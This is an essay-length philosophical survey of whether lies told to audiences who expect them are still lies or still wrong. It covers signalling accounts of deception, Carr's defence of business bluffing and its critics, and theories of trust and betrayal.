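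Mahon's *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* distinguishes ordinary lies from bluffs by whether the speaker thinks the audience trusts him. An ordinary liar thinks it does, while a double bluffer thinks it secretly distrusts him. Once the distrust is out in the open, the audience may expect a double bluff, and the speaker can exploit that with a triple bluff. For example, if Pavel is going to Minsk, he can tell Trofim "Pinsk" and hope that Trofim will mistake this for a double bluff and believe him.

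Under the traditional definition, this is a lie, because Pavel says something he thinks is false and intends Trofim to believe it, whatever Trofim's reason for believing it. Philosophers who define lying as a breach of trust do not count it as a lie, because Pavel never asks for Trofim's trust.

Bluffs of this kind are risky because the speaker has to guess how many steps ahead the listener is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more reliable method. Sarah wants Andrew to believe, falsely, that Kraft is about to bid for Cadbury, but Andrew distrusts her. She gets Charlie, whom Andrew trusts, to tell him that Kraft is about to bid and that Sarah believes it isn't. Sarah then tells Andrew that Kraft is about to bid. Andrew concludes that she is trying to lie to him but is mistaken, so he believes the bid is coming. His distrust is justified, but Sarah can use it to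 deceive him because she knows about it.

### Deception as a change in belief

The traditional definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so deceiving, unlike lying, requires success. This definition is hard to apply to the dealers' customers. A buyer who thinks a car is 78% likely to be sound doesn't outright believe that it is, and she was already 70% confident before the dealer spoke.

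Several philosophers allow that a person can be a victim of deception without forming an outright belief. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis describe a poker player whose large bet does not convince her opponent that she has a strong hand, but creates enough doubt to make him fold.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition of deception in 2010. A signal is misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state of the world or raises it for a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically, and they benefit while the receiver is worse off. Skyrms judges both outcomes against what each side would have got if the receiver had known the truth.

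Skyrms leaves intention out of his definition of deception so that it can cover fireflies, butterflies and even bacteria. He requires instead that the sender benefit, which explains why the misleading signal keeps recurring and is not an accident. This requirement is also useful for a distrusted channel, where a salesman may say "sound" from habit, without any plan for the customer in front of him, and the habit may survive in the trade because it is profitable.

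Fallis and Lewis accept this view in outline but argue that Skyrms's test for a misleading signal is too broad. They imagine a species whose females are land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers. Land-dwelling and amphibious females give one signal, and aquatic females give another. A male who receives the first signal mates on the beach, which is the best choice when he can't tell which of the two types he has met.

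When an amphibious female gives the signal, the male's probability that she is land-dwelling rises from a third to a half, so the signal is misleading by Skyrms's test. She scores 10 on the beach but would score 2 if he knew her type, and he scores 8 when he could have scored 10. Skyrms must therefore call the signal deception. Yet it amounts to a true statement, "I am either land-dwelling or amphibious", and it also raises the male's probability for her true type from a third to a half.

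A common way to measure the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities is to square the gap between each probability and its correct value, which is 1 for the truth and 0 for everything else, and add up the squares. By this measure, the signal leaves the male better informed overall, since his inaccuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

Whether a falsehood leaves the listener worse informed can depend on how accuracy is measured. When the seeker whose object was to the north heard "south" from a hostile witness, her probability for north rose from 1/4 to 1/3, so by a measure that counts only the probability of the truth, the witness helped her. But her probability for south rose to 2/3. The sum of squared errors rose from 0.75 to 0.89, which fits better with her setting off in the wrong direction.

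In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez raises a related objection, arguing that Skyrms's theory counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. The dispute bears on the executive's claim that everyone lies all the time. Kant held that universal deception is impossible, but Skyrms claimed to have found a stable example of it. Fallis and Lewis reply that his example does not involve deception.

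Sobel compares beliefs differently. His test ignores what the listener believed beforehand and asks what she would have believed if the speaker had sent another message. A message is deceptive if some other available message would have left her closer to the truth, in the following sense:

beliefs after this message = p × beliefs after the other message + (1 − p) × beliefs that rule out the truth

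Here p is less than 1, and the other message must give the truth some probability. If the hostile witness had said "north", the seeker would have assigned a probability of 2/3 to north and 1/3 to south. Her belief after hearing "south" is an equal mixture of that belief and certainty that the object is to the south, so p is 1/2 and the witness deceives her. The amphibious female does not deceive the male, because the only other signal in use would have convinced him that she was aquatic, and so given the truth no probability.

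Sobel also does not require that the speaker gain or the listener lose. He calls a message damaging if another message would have led the listener to a better decision, but he treats damage as a separate question.

### The dealers and their customers

In the town where dealers admit some of the damage, an informed buyer who hears "sound" is 78% confident that the car is sound. Such buyers are right on average. If each pays the average value of the 90 cars that dealers call sound, the 70 who get a sound car gain $1,333 each and the 20 who get a damaged one lose $4,667 each, so the gains and losses cancel out.

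Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who modelled the stock analyst with naive investors, would say that none of these buyers is deceived. According to Sobel, they call a listener deceived only if the speaker exploits the listener's false belief, and they count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the listener's prior information and the speaker's actual habits. A belief of 78% is not false in this sense, because those habits justify it.

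But each of the 20 unlucky buyers has moved from 70% to 78% confidence in something false, and has overpaid as a result. The dispute over Skyrms's test doesn't arise here, because the car can only be sound or damaged, and any rise in confidence in the false possibility lowers confidence in the true one by the same amount. The dealer also gains at the buyer's expense, so he deceives her by Skyrms's standard and by Fallis and Lewis's. Sobel agrees, because the buyer would have known the truth if the dealer had said "damaged". Sobel acknowledges that a rational listener is not deceived "on average". Such a listener knows that speakers will sometimes mislead her, but she could prevent this only by ignoring them altogether and losing what they do reveal.

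One might object that a dealer who calls a faulty car "sound" tells the buyer nothing false. Since dealers are known to use the word for some faulty cars too, it means only that the car is either sound or one they lie about, which is true. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, address the same problem for animal mimics, whose victims also learn only that they face either the real thing or an imitation. They propose a new account of what signals mean, on which mimics do mislead. *Propositional content in signalling systems* bases a signal's meaning on the information it would carry in the nearest equilibrium in which each state of the world had its own signal. On that view, "sound" would still mean sound, because it would convey that if dealers used a different word for each kind of car.

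In a town where dealers call every car sound, a buyer who is 70% confident that a car is sound remains 70% confident after the dealer says so. According to Skyrms and to Fallis and Lewis, a signal that changes no probabilities cannot mislead anyone. On Sobel's account, the dealer has deceived the buyer if she would have believed him had he admitted the car was damaged, even though her confidence never changed. If she would have ignored that admission too, no message could have changed her mind, so he has not deceived her.

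| Account | Buyer of a damaged car moves from 70% to 78% | Buyer of a damaged car stays at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Deceived | Not deceived |
| Fallis and Lewis | Deceived | Not deceived |
| Kartik and colleagues | Not deceived | Not deceived |
| Sobel | Deceived | Deceived if she would have believed an admission |

In a real car lot, the buyer probably would have believed an admission of damage, because a dealer has little reason to invent it. Under some traditional definitions, such as Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's, a person can deceive someone by causing her to keep a false belief that she would otherwise have given up. A dealer who says "sound" to avoid admitting damage has a very similar effect on the buyer's misplaced confidence.

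However, if silence would also leave the buyer at 70%, then silence also counts as deceptive under Sobel's test. He accepts a similar result for speakers who reveal part of the truth when they could credibly reveal all of it. Anyone who thinks that withholding information leaves people uninformed but does not deceive them will prefer to say that the dealer conceals the damage without deceiving the buyer about it.

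### When only part of the audience knows

An audience in which everyone expects the falsehood is rare. If one buyer in ten is naive and dealers still call every car sound, the other nine will remain 70% confident that a car is sound, while the naive buyer will be certain of it even when the car is damaged. The same advertising claim can therefore deceive some readers without changing what the rest believe. Average confidence across the audience would hide this, because a small shift in the average can come from a few people being completely wrong.

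When only some customers are distrustful, the dealer can also intend to deceive, which seemed impossible when everyone distrusted him. He doesn't know which customers are naive, so he can hope that the next one is, even if he thinks it unlikely. The fraudster, similarly, needn't think that any particular reader will reply. The dealer would fall outside the traditional definition only if he were certain that this buyer would disbelieve him, and "everyone knows" seldom justifies that much certainty.

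The referee's position is less clear. Suppose he rates a 7 as a 9, knowing that one committee member, who is new to the country, will take the score literally. She forms a false belief, so on Sobel's account he deceives her while informing her colleagues. On the traditional definition, he lies to her if he wants her to make this mistake because he is counting on her vote, but not if he only foresees it.

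## The argument that deception is acceptable where everyone expects it

An expected falsehood may be acceptable even if it is still a lie. The writer Albert Carr gave the best-known defence of this view in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968). He compared business to poker, in which players bluff and nobody thinks less of them for it.

### Carr's argument

Carr's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

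1. Executives sometimes have to deceive, by misstating facts, concealing them or exaggerating.
2. An executive who refuses to do so is at a heavy disadvantage.
3. People in business know about these practices and accept them, as poker players accept bluffing.
4. Where nobody expects the truth, a falsehood is no longer a falsehood.
5. Business, like poker, has its own ethics, and its rules are the laws of the land.
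6. A bluff that breaks no law is therefore ethical.

The maxim about falsehood comes from Henry Taylor, a British official who published a book on statesmanship in 1836. The Spectator described the book that year as a series of essays drawn from Taylor's experience rather than an attempt to set out the principles of politics.

The pressure on executives explains why they deceive but does not excuse it, just as the risk of losing business does not excuse a contractor who pays bribes. Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, doubts that the pressure is real. He says salespeople who bluff must constantly look for new customers, while honest ones rely on referrals, though he gives no figures.

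Kirkpatrick also objects to treating the law as the whole of business ethics, since laws can be immoral and immoral acts can be legal. Legal limits on deception also differ from people's expectations. A dealer who hides a bent frame may be committing fraud even if every buyer expects it. By contrast, Sherwood notes that the model conduct rules for American lawyers make an exception for what lawyers say in a negotiation about the price they would settle for.

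There is some evidence that people accept lies in bargaining. Sherwood cites a British survey in which Mitchell and Chan asked consumers about fifty kinds of dubious behaviour, six of which involved lying. Respondents thought lying about one's finances when negotiating the price of a new car was less wrong than any of the other lies except lying about one's age to get a pint of beer. But this was a lie told by the customer, so the result doesn't show that customers accept being lied to by dealers.

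The course outline *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* lists further doubts about the poker analogy: business affects people's livelihoods, people often cannot choose whether to take part, and it is unclear whether everyone involved has accepted the alternative rules.

Taylor's maxim could hold in a conversation for several reasons. The listener may not be misled, may have agreed to the lies, may be lying too, or may benefit from the practice. Defenders of bluffing have relied on each reason, and each needs different evidence.

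### Nobody is misled

The Theology of Work Project reads Carr as saying that bluffing is not deception because everyone knows the rules. The claim is most plausible for reservation prices, meaning the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) imagines a house seller who tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will take, when he would take $80,000. If the buyer is a professional who hears this as an opening position and guesses that he would accept about $80,000, she has not formed a false belief.

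Dees and Cramton (1995), who criticize bluffing, accept in *Deception and Mutual Trust* that skilled negotiators may decode each other's false statements with little harm. They do not count such statements as deception, because the speaker does not expect to mislead anyone.

Sherwood replies that a speaker who doesn't expect to be believed has no reason to lie. In his example, Zach wants to sell a packaging machine to Abe, a regular customer. Zach's boss is desperate to sell one and would almost give it away, and no other customer has enquired. Zach tells Abe that there is considerable interest and that his boss forbids discounts. An hour later they agree on 20% off. Sherwood thinks it more credible that Zach hoped Abe would at least partly believe him than that he was saying things both men knew were meaningless.

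That is probably right about Zach, but people can have a reason to say things nobody takes literally, as referees do when they inflate a score. If sellers always ask for $10,000 more than the lowest price they would accept, buyers will assume that an honest seller who names his true minimum would take $10,000 less.

A more serious difficulty is that real negotiators do mislead each other. According to Dees and Cramton, anyone who has supervised classroom negotiations has seen students become indignant when they learn how much better a price they could have got. Some may have been annoyed only with themselves, but students who had correctly interpreted what their opponents said would already have known roughly what price they could get.

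Negotiators also lie about facts that the other side has no way to work out. In a simulation by Aquino and Becker, which Sherwood describes, 96 MBA students represented a vehicle manufacturer that was buying an aluminium hood. They knew that the part would be obsolete in three years, which made the contract less attractive to the supplier. When the supplier asked how long the contract was likely to last, 55% lied, 43% concealed the answer and 2% told the truth. A supplier may know that buyers often lie about such things and still have no idea that the part will be obsolete in three years.

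### Taking part is consent

People sometimes agree to let others lie to them. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* (Strudler, 2023) describes Liar, Liar, a parlour game in which players score points by telling convincing lies about their own lives. Anyone who plays invites the others to lie, so a player could not reasonably complain halfway through that he had never agreed to it.

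The philosopher Sissela Bok holds that mutual deceit of this kind requires those taking part to know the rules, accept them and be free to decline. Knowing the rules is not enough, because a person can expect something without consenting to it. A traveller may expect pickpockets on a crowded train, move her wallet to an inside pocket and board anyway because she has to get to work. She still has her claim to the wallet, which she would have given up if she had agreed to let someone take it.

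Someone who agrees to an activity also doesn't agree to everything that tends to come with it. Strudler imagines a person who asks a friend for a lift, knowing that the friend sometimes drives drunk but hoping he is sober today. If the friend is drunk and crashes, the passenger can still complain. Similarly, a customer who chooses to bargain with a car dealer may see the dealer's lies as an ugly part of something she has to do.

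Sherwood goes further and argues that tacit consent to lies makes no sense in a negotiation. If both sides had consented, they could say so openly without changing anything. But a negotiator who added "this may or may not be true" to every claim would be telling the other side nothing. Philosophers influenced by Kant similarly argue that valid consent has to be informed, so a speaker who asks permission to lie about whether it is raining has to reveal that it is raining, which ruins the lie.

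Strudler answers that people can consent to a lie without knowing which statement it will be. Someone could ask a listener for permission to tell one lie among the many things he will say in the next five minutes. The listener can agree with full understanding and still believe the lie.

Some research on human subjects uses consent of this sort. Psychologists often hide the purpose of a study because participants would behave differently if they knew it. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed a procedure they call authorised deception. Before people join, the researchers tell them that the description of the study is inaccurate in some respect and that they will learn the truth afterwards. People are free to decline, and those who take part agree to be deceived without knowing which part of the description is false. Their consent is still limited, because someone who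 agrees to a misleading account of a study's purpose has not agreed to a misleading account of a drug's side effects.

A useful check on a claim of tacit consent is to ask what would happen if the practice were announced. A poker club could put up a sign saying that players bluff, and the game would go on as before. A university could print "our referees add two points" on its letters, and a reader from abroad would be better informed. A car dealer who put up a sign saying "we call some damaged cars sound" would probably lose customers who had not known about the practice or had not accepted it.

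Strudler concludes that nothing suggests people generally consent to lies in business. Sherwood adds two reasons why taking part does not amount to consent. First, many people cannot decline, because managers have to negotiate as part of their job and people have to buy food, clothing and transport. Second, the lies also affect people outside the negotiation, whereas in poker usually only the players can lose. If Zach gets a higher price for the packaging machine, patients and health systems may pay more for medicines.

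### Permission without consent

Strudler gives up the consent argument but still thinks that some lies are permissible without consent. He imagines a puritan called Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that bluffing is wrong and that he does not consent to it. The other players laugh and deal him in. Strudler thinks they do not wrong Paolo when they bluff, even though he has refused consent.

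Strudler explains this with the legal idea of assumption of risk. A person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. Paolo knew that the others would bluff, he could have stayed away, and it would be unfair to make them change their game for him. The traveller on the train also knows the risk, but it is unfair for thieves to impose it on her.

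When people have the same expectations, whether deception is acceptable therefore depends on fairness, and Strudler uses fairness to limit his defence of bluffing. He thinks that a customer who knowingly bargains with a car dealer normally assumes the risk of lies about the dealer's lowest price, since she can protect herself by misstating the most she would pay. But she does not assume the risk of lies about what she is buying, because those lies harm her disproportionately. A naive buyer who does not know that dealers bluff assumes neither risk.

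The account leaves unclear how safe a practice must be before participants bear its risks. Strudler discusses a factory worker who disables a safety device and injures herself. Courts have sided with workers in such cases when the device was easy to defeat. He thinks the worker would bear the risk if management had made the device hard to disable, but he admits that the line is hard to draw. It is equally hard to say how much a seller in a negotiation must do to make sure a buyer understands the game.

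### Deceiving someone who is deceiving you

As Sherwood reports it, Carson's principle allows negotiators to lie about their position if the other side is doing the same and is likely to harm them by it. This defence requires neither agreement nor ignorance of the rules. It must be clear that the other side is lying. If it isn't, Carson says, the default is not to lie.

The house sale shows how a lie can work as a defence. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $100,000, the seller would accept $80,000, and they agree to split the difference between the limits they state. If both are honest, the price is $90,000. If the seller claims that his limit is $90,000 and the buyer is honest, the price rises to $95,000. If she then claims that her limit is also $90,000, her lie cancels the effect of his and the price falls back to $90,000.

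Sherwood objects that the conditions for self-defence are almost never all met at once. If the buyer is sure that the seller is lying, she won't believe him, so his lie can't harm her. Carson replies that even a failed attempt at deception can unsettle the buyer, weaken her resolve or provoke her into showing how much she wants the house. He concedes that the objection has force and that his principle seldom justifies lying.

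Sherwood's objection is a little hasty, because a listener can know that a source often lies and still be harmed by a particular lie. This happened to the twenty informed buyers who overpaid for damaged cars. But they could not tell whether their own dealer was lying, so they did not meet Carson's requirement of clarity. The house buyer cannot tell whether the seller is lying either. If his limit really is $90,000, an honest split would give a price of $95,000, and her "defensive" lie costs an honest man $5,000.

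She can also protect herself by offering $90,000 without stating a limit. If she refuses in every negotiation to say whether an offer is her best one, even when she has reached her limit, the seller can't infer anything from her refusal. This answers the objection, which negotiators sometimes raise, that refusing is impractical because it reveals that the buyer could offer more.

Dees and Cramton defend a more permissive principle, under which the obligation to avoid conduct such as bluffing weakens, and may disappear, when people in that setting have no reasonable grounds for trusting one another and anyone who held back alone would face significant extra losses or risks. The principle can apply even if the other side isn't lying. Strudler objected that an earlier version would let a software entrepreneur beat up a ruthless competitor to get his trade secrets. Dees and Cramton answer that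 the law has already "tamed" physical violence, so the entrepreneur should call the police, and that failing to obtain a secret is a missed gain rather than a significant loss.

This reply deals with violence, but the principle still lets people lie to counterparts who would have been honest. In *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, Cramton and Dees (1993) attribute much of the undesirable deception in negotiation to such defensive behaviour. People suspect others, deceive them as a precaution and so confirm their suspicions. Cramton and Dees accept this consequence. They think an individual may be blameless for bluffing even though the world would be better with less of it, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person has reason to defect but all would do better if nobody did.

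### A practice that benefits both sides

Strudler has argued since 1995 that lies about reservation prices can help both negotiators. Each needs some idea of the other's limit to know whether a deal is possible. But if one negotiator reveals her limit, the other may conceal his and press her to settle at hers. Exaggerated claims let both sides reveal information gradually while protecting themselves from this pressure.

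Strudler's main example comes from Madrid, where he had to move about ten boxes from a hotel to an apartment. A taxi had already carried them from the airport, but this driver feigned shock and said that there were far too many. When Strudler offered to pay extra, the driver shook his head, so Strudler paid the fare on the meter and rented a car. He later realised that the driver had wanted to bargain. Strudler could have proposed two trips, and the driver could then have agreed to one trip for nearly the price of two. On this reading, the false "too many" meant "this will be expensive", which was true.

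Sherwood points out that the story is just as good an example of the opposite, because Strudler believed the lie and a deal that suited both men fell through. In Sherwood's numerical example, Abe would pay up to 90% of the list price for Zach's machine and Zach would accept as little as 75%, so any price in between would suit them both. But if Zach insists on the full price, Abe says he can pay no more than 70%, and each believes the other, they will see a gap of 30 points and walk away.

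Fritz Allhoff argued in 2003 that bluffing is permissible because rational negotiators should all endorse it. Carson replied that not all negotiators endorse lying about reservation prices. He gave the example of a naive adolescent buying a used car, and said that he did not consent either. His reply shows that not all negotiators have agreed to bluffing, but Allhoff could answer that they would agree if they thought about it rationally.

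Whether people would endorse bluffing depends on the alternatives. Bluffing may well be better than a rule that everyone must reveal their limits, since some people would break the rule and exploit the rest. But negotiators can keep their limits private without lying, and Kirkpatrick holds that neither side owes the other this information. Dees and Cramton mention appliance stores that guarantee to match lower prices, car dealers who offer fixed prices, and services that tell customers what a dealer paid for a car. People who could choose one of these arrangements would have less reason to endorse bluffing.

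Strudler's case is strongest where such alternatives are missing and the parties will never meet again. He accepts that honesty may matter more in a long relationship, where trust is worth building. He also compares bluffing to courtship, in which people hide minor flaws and often end up happy together. But a practice that benefits both negotiators can still harm patients, competitors or taxpayers, and an argument based only on the negotiators' interests leaves out that harm.

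### Six practices compared

The table applies the four arguments to familiar cases. The last column gives the condition that most clearly fails in each case. The used-car sales case covers claims about a car's condition, not its price.

| Practice | Nobody is misled | Taking part is consent | Self-defence | Both sides would endorse it | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | No, since bluffs often work | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Nothing, if players know the game and can leave |
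| Bazaar haggling | Mostly, among regulars | Often, for souvenirs | Seldom | Plausibly | Knowledge, for newcomers; freedom to decline, for essentials |
| Reservation prices | Only among skilled negotiators | Rarely | Seldom | Disputed | Acceptance |
| Inflated references | Only if readers know the scale | No | Only against other referees | Doubtful | Acceptance by other candidates |
| Used-car sales | No | No | No | No | Acceptance, and often freedom to decline |
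| Campaign promises | No | No | Only against rival candidates | Doubtful | Freedom to decline |

In poker, consent justifies a bluff even when it succeeds, so the claim that the players see through it is unnecessary.

Sherwood accepts that tourists who haggle in a bazaar may consent to some lies, because everyone knows the custom and nobody needs a souvenir. He adds that many of them consent grudgingly, since the alternative is to go without. A local family buying food at the same stalls has less choice.

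A referee can say that he inflates his student's scores only to protect the student from other referees' inflation. But the practice puts candidates whose referees write honestly at a disadvantage, and those candidates never agreed to it.

Candidates for office can similarly excuse false promises by saying that their rivals promise too much and that voters would punish restraint. Rivals' lies may harm these candidates, but they direct their own lies at voters, who have not deceived anyone. Some voters discount all promises, but others believe them. Voters cannot escape the effects by not voting, because they will still live under the government that the promises helped to elect.

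## Whether a speaker can betray a listener who does not trust

People who discover a lie often complain, "But I trusted you." A buyer who never believed the dealer can't say that, even if she never agreed to his lies. This suggests another excuse for lying to a distrustful audience:

1. The distinctive wrong of a lie is that it betrays the listener's trust.
2. A speaker cannot betray trust that the listener does not have.
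3. This listener does not trust the speaker.
4. A lie to her therefore lacks the distinctive wrong of lying.

This conclusion is weaker than Carr's, because the lie may still be wrong in other ways. Millum (2024), in *Lying To Our Children*, finds three kinds of reason in the literature for thinking a lie wrong: it has bad consequences, it breaches trust, or it interferes with the listener's autonomy. In his example of the third kind, Ana tells Bernardo that she is collecting for a lung cancer charity, but she means to spend the money on a holiday. If Bernardo suspects she is lying but gives her a little in case she is honest, he hardly trusts her, yet her lie has still interfered with his decision about his own money.

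The first premise is meant to explain why lying seems worse than other deception. A dealer who paints over rust lets the buyer draw her own conclusion, whereas one who says there is no rust asks her to take his word. But Millum points out that people also trust each other not to mislead them with true statements, so lies are not the only deceptions that breach trust. Seana Shiffrin, whose account of lying does not rest on trust, would reject the premise.

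### What trust adds to reliance

The second premise depends on what trust is, though it sounds true by definition. Baier observed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people can go on relying on someone after they stop trusting him. If somebody has poisoned food on a local shop's shelves, customers may still have to shop there. They may rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They trust him only if they also count on his good will, such as his not wanting them to come to harm. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have let them down.

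According to Baier, people who trust someone accept that he could harm them but do not expect him to. A buyer who expects a dealer to lie about damage does not, in this sense, trust the dealer about the damage.

Richard Holton argued in 1994 that trust must involve more than relying on someone's good will, because a confidence trickster does that too. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, illustrates this with Maria, who falsely tells her flatmate Izzy that she has a deadline and no money, so that Izzy will buy her dinner. Maria relies on Izzy's kindness but doesn't trust her. Holton's solution was that people who trust take a "participant stance", which means they regard the other person as someone they could resent or thank, and are ready to feel betrayed if she lets them down. Maria would be annoyed if her trick failed, but she would not feel betrayed.

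The parent who expected a false answer about Saturday night did take this stance towards their daughter, since they were angry with her, but they did not rely on her answer. So on Holton's account, the parent held her responsible for telling the truth without trusting her to tell it.

Karen Jones kept the idea of good will but made it more specific. *Betraying Trust* (O'Neil, 2017) draws partly on her work in proposing that someone who trusts expects the other person to respond favourably to the fact that she is relying on him. For example, a buyer might tell a dealer that she will lose her job if the car breaks down. She trusts him if she expects this to make him more careful about what he says, but not if she expects him to see an easy sale.

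Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment instead of good will. On her view, we trust someone to do something when we believe he has a commitment to do it and rely on him to meet that commitment. We distrust him when we believe he has the commitment but do not rely on him to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but the person has made no commitment to supply them. If he eats everything one day, he has not betrayed the colleague, who would be odd to start distrusting him.

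Distrust is therefore more than a lack of trust. A poker player neither trusts nor distrusts her opponent to reveal his hand through his bets, because she doesn't rely on him to do so and doesn't think he has a commitment to do so. A buyer who resents dealers' lies thinks that dealers have a commitment to tell the truth and expects them to break it. According to Kirton, Hawley allows that people can take on commitments implicitly, through a role or a convention, unless they warn others not to rely on them. A dealer could therefore have a commitment to be honest without ever promising to be.

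The third premise is true of both the poker player and the resentful buyer, but Hawley thinks a person can betray someone who distrusts him. Jesus knew that Judas would betray him, so he did not trust Judas, and yet Judas betrayed him. Kirton gives a more everyday case, in which a woman correctly suspects her partner of cheating, and the affair is still a betrayal even though she suspected it.

Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, answers that trust lies primarily in how people behave and only secondarily in what they think. Whatever Jesus foresaw, he trusted Judas in that he made himself reliant on Judas in a common undertaking. By the same reasoning, a buyer who suspects the dealer but buys the car on his word trusts him, so the third premise is false in her case. Stout would still hesitate to call the dealer's lie a betrayal, because he reserves that word for relationships with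 a commitment to loyalty, such as friendships or the defence of a country. Buying a car does not usually create such a commitment.

A listener's feelings do not settle whether the speaker betrayed her. Kirton discusses a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The rescuers took the officers out of the lifeboats first and left him and others clinging to a raft for six or seven more hours, and some of them drowned in that time. This was normal military procedure, but he felt that his own side had let him down. Kirton uses the case to argue, against Hawley, that people can feel betrayed when nobody has broken a commitment. People can also fail to feel betrayed when someone has broken one. A buyer who has heard a hundred lies from dealers may shrug at the next one, though she has as much ground for complaint as a buyer who is furious.

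### What a betrayal of trust violates

O'Neil asks which obligation a person breaks when he betrays someone's trust. Suppose a woman trusts a friend to pick her up from the station. On O'Neil's account, the obligation must have five properties:

- It is special. Only the friend has it, and he owes it only to her.
- It is specific. He must do exactly what she trusts him to do, so he can betray her trust even if he arranges another lift for her.
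- It is exclusive. It covers nothing else. If she trusts him to pick her up but not to leave her purse alone, he does not betray her trust by stealing from the purse.
- It is trust-based. He would not have it if she did not trust him.
- It is knowledge-based. He must know that she trusts him.

The fourth property amounts to the second premise. O'Neil says that a person accused of betraying someone's trust can always defend himself by showing that there was no trust to betray. The fifth property gives some liars a further defence. A dealer who sincerely thinks no customer believes him does not betray the one who does, though he may have been careless not to notice that she believed him.

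O'Neil looks for an obligation with all five properties in the case of Andy, who is going to a conference and relies on Sara to feed his lab mice. If Sara finds out that he is relying on her but has promised nothing, she may have a duty to help. But Jonathan, who also knows and could feed the mice just as easily, may have the same duty. Sara can also meet hers by warning Andy in time. If she has promised to feed the mice, a warning is not enough. But her obligation to keep the promise would exist even if Andy had never trusted her to keep it, so it is not based on trust.

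O'Neil concludes that trust creates a second obligation, to respect an obligation that already exists. Andy honours Sara by expecting her to keep her promise to feed the mice, provided he thinks she is at least somewhat reliably disposed to keep it. To value that honour properly, she must live up to it. Andy would not honour her if he expected her to keep the promise only because she happened to be in a good mood that week. Similarly, a buyer does not honour a dealer if she believes him only because an inspector is standing beside him.

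If trust does not create the original obligation to be truthful, a lack of trust does not remove it. A dealer who owes buyers the truth about damage wrongs a distrustful buyer once by lying to her, and a trusting buyer twice, because he also betrays her trust. If he owed them no truth, as in poker, even a trusting listener could not accuse him of betrayal, because there would be no obligation for her trust to reinforce. Whether the distrustful buyer has a complaint therefore depends on what the dealer owed her before she formed any opinion of him, a question O'Neil's account of betrayal is not meant to settle.

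O'Neil also recognises betrayals that do not depend on trust. A person can be disloyal to a friend who has stopped trusting him, or break a promise that nobody expected him to keep. A professional can also violate a duty to act in a distrustful client's interests. For example, a financial adviser who lies about his fees betrays his client in this sense, even if she suspects him and checks every bill. O'Neil thinks it misleading to call this a betrayal of trust. In his terms, Judas could be disloyal to Jesus without betraying his trust, so Hawley's example does not refute the second premise. But it does show that a liar can be guilty of some kinds of betrayal even if nobody trusted him.

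Some listeners who expect a lie decide to give the speaker a chance anyway. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, because it is meant to make the other person more trustworthy. Suppose the parent thinks their daughter will probably lie about next Saturday too, but lets her go out on her word, hoping she will live up to it. O'Neil suggests that this kind of trust may be a gift, and that it would be ungrateful to wrong the giver. He does not call this a betrayal of trust, because gratitude forbids the daughter to wrong her parent in any way, not just by lying about Saturday. Even so, her lie would be ungrateful, which it would not be if the parent had ignored what she said.

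### What the speaker offers

Other philosophers look for the wrong in what the speaker does, whatever the listener thinks of him. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that when one person asserts something to another, the listener has a right to expect that the speaker believes it. Lee (2010), in *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*, lays out their argument. A dealer who asserts that a car is sound gives the buyer this right. If he does not believe what he asserts, he violates her right and so does wrong. If he only paints over the rust, he gives her no such right, which is why Chisholm and Feehan, who call lying "essentially a breach of faith", think it is worse than trickery.

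A right to expect honesty concerns what the dealer ought to do, so the buyer can have it while predicting that the dealer will lie. Similarly, a man who promises to repay a loan still owes the money even if the lender has privately written it off. If assertions resemble promises in this respect, a liar breaks faith by violating his pledge, even if the listener never believed him. The first premise of the argument would then be false.

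However, Chisholm and Feehan hold that a speaker asserts something only if he thinks the circumstances justify his listener in believing that he accepts it. Under this definition, a dealer who knows that his customers have good reason to disbelieve him might assert nothing, and so give them no right to expect honesty. Carson rejected the definition for much the same reason. Anyone who wants to give distrustful listeners that right needs a less demanding definition of assertion.

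In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) argues that telling someone something means inviting their trust. For example, a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. She intends him to gain a reason to believe her simply by recognising this intention, not by weighing evidence of her reliability. If he understands her but gives her word no weight, he has declined the invitation. Hinchman says she has still told him the time, but the act is not "consummated" until he accepts.

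Telling someone something also makes the speaker answerable to that person. If somebody later challenges the man about the time, he can ask the woman for her reasons and complain that she misled him if she had none. Someone who overheard her can't make the same complaint. A dealer might exploit this by remarking to a colleague, within the buyer's hearing, that there is nothing wrong with the car. He could then deceive the buyer without telling her anything.

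Richard Moran similarly holds that when a speaker tells someone something, he freely takes responsibility for its truth by giving his assurance. The listener may doubt that assurance and still hold him to it, just as a customer may hold a company to a guarantee she never expected it to honour.

It is less clear that an insincere invitation wrongs someone who turns it down. In his 2005 paper, Hinchman says that a speaker abuses the relationship if the listener trusts her and she fails to live up to that trust. On that description, a lying dealer whose customer disbelieves him has only attempted an abuse. But in the later *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman says that a speaker who gives his word takes on an obligation to be worthy of the other person's trust. A dealer who gives his word that a damaged car is sound is unworthy of trust as soon as he speaks, before the buyer decides whether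 to believe him. The later claim fits better with how people talk about broken promises, since people think a borrower still owes the money even if the lender doubted he would repay it.

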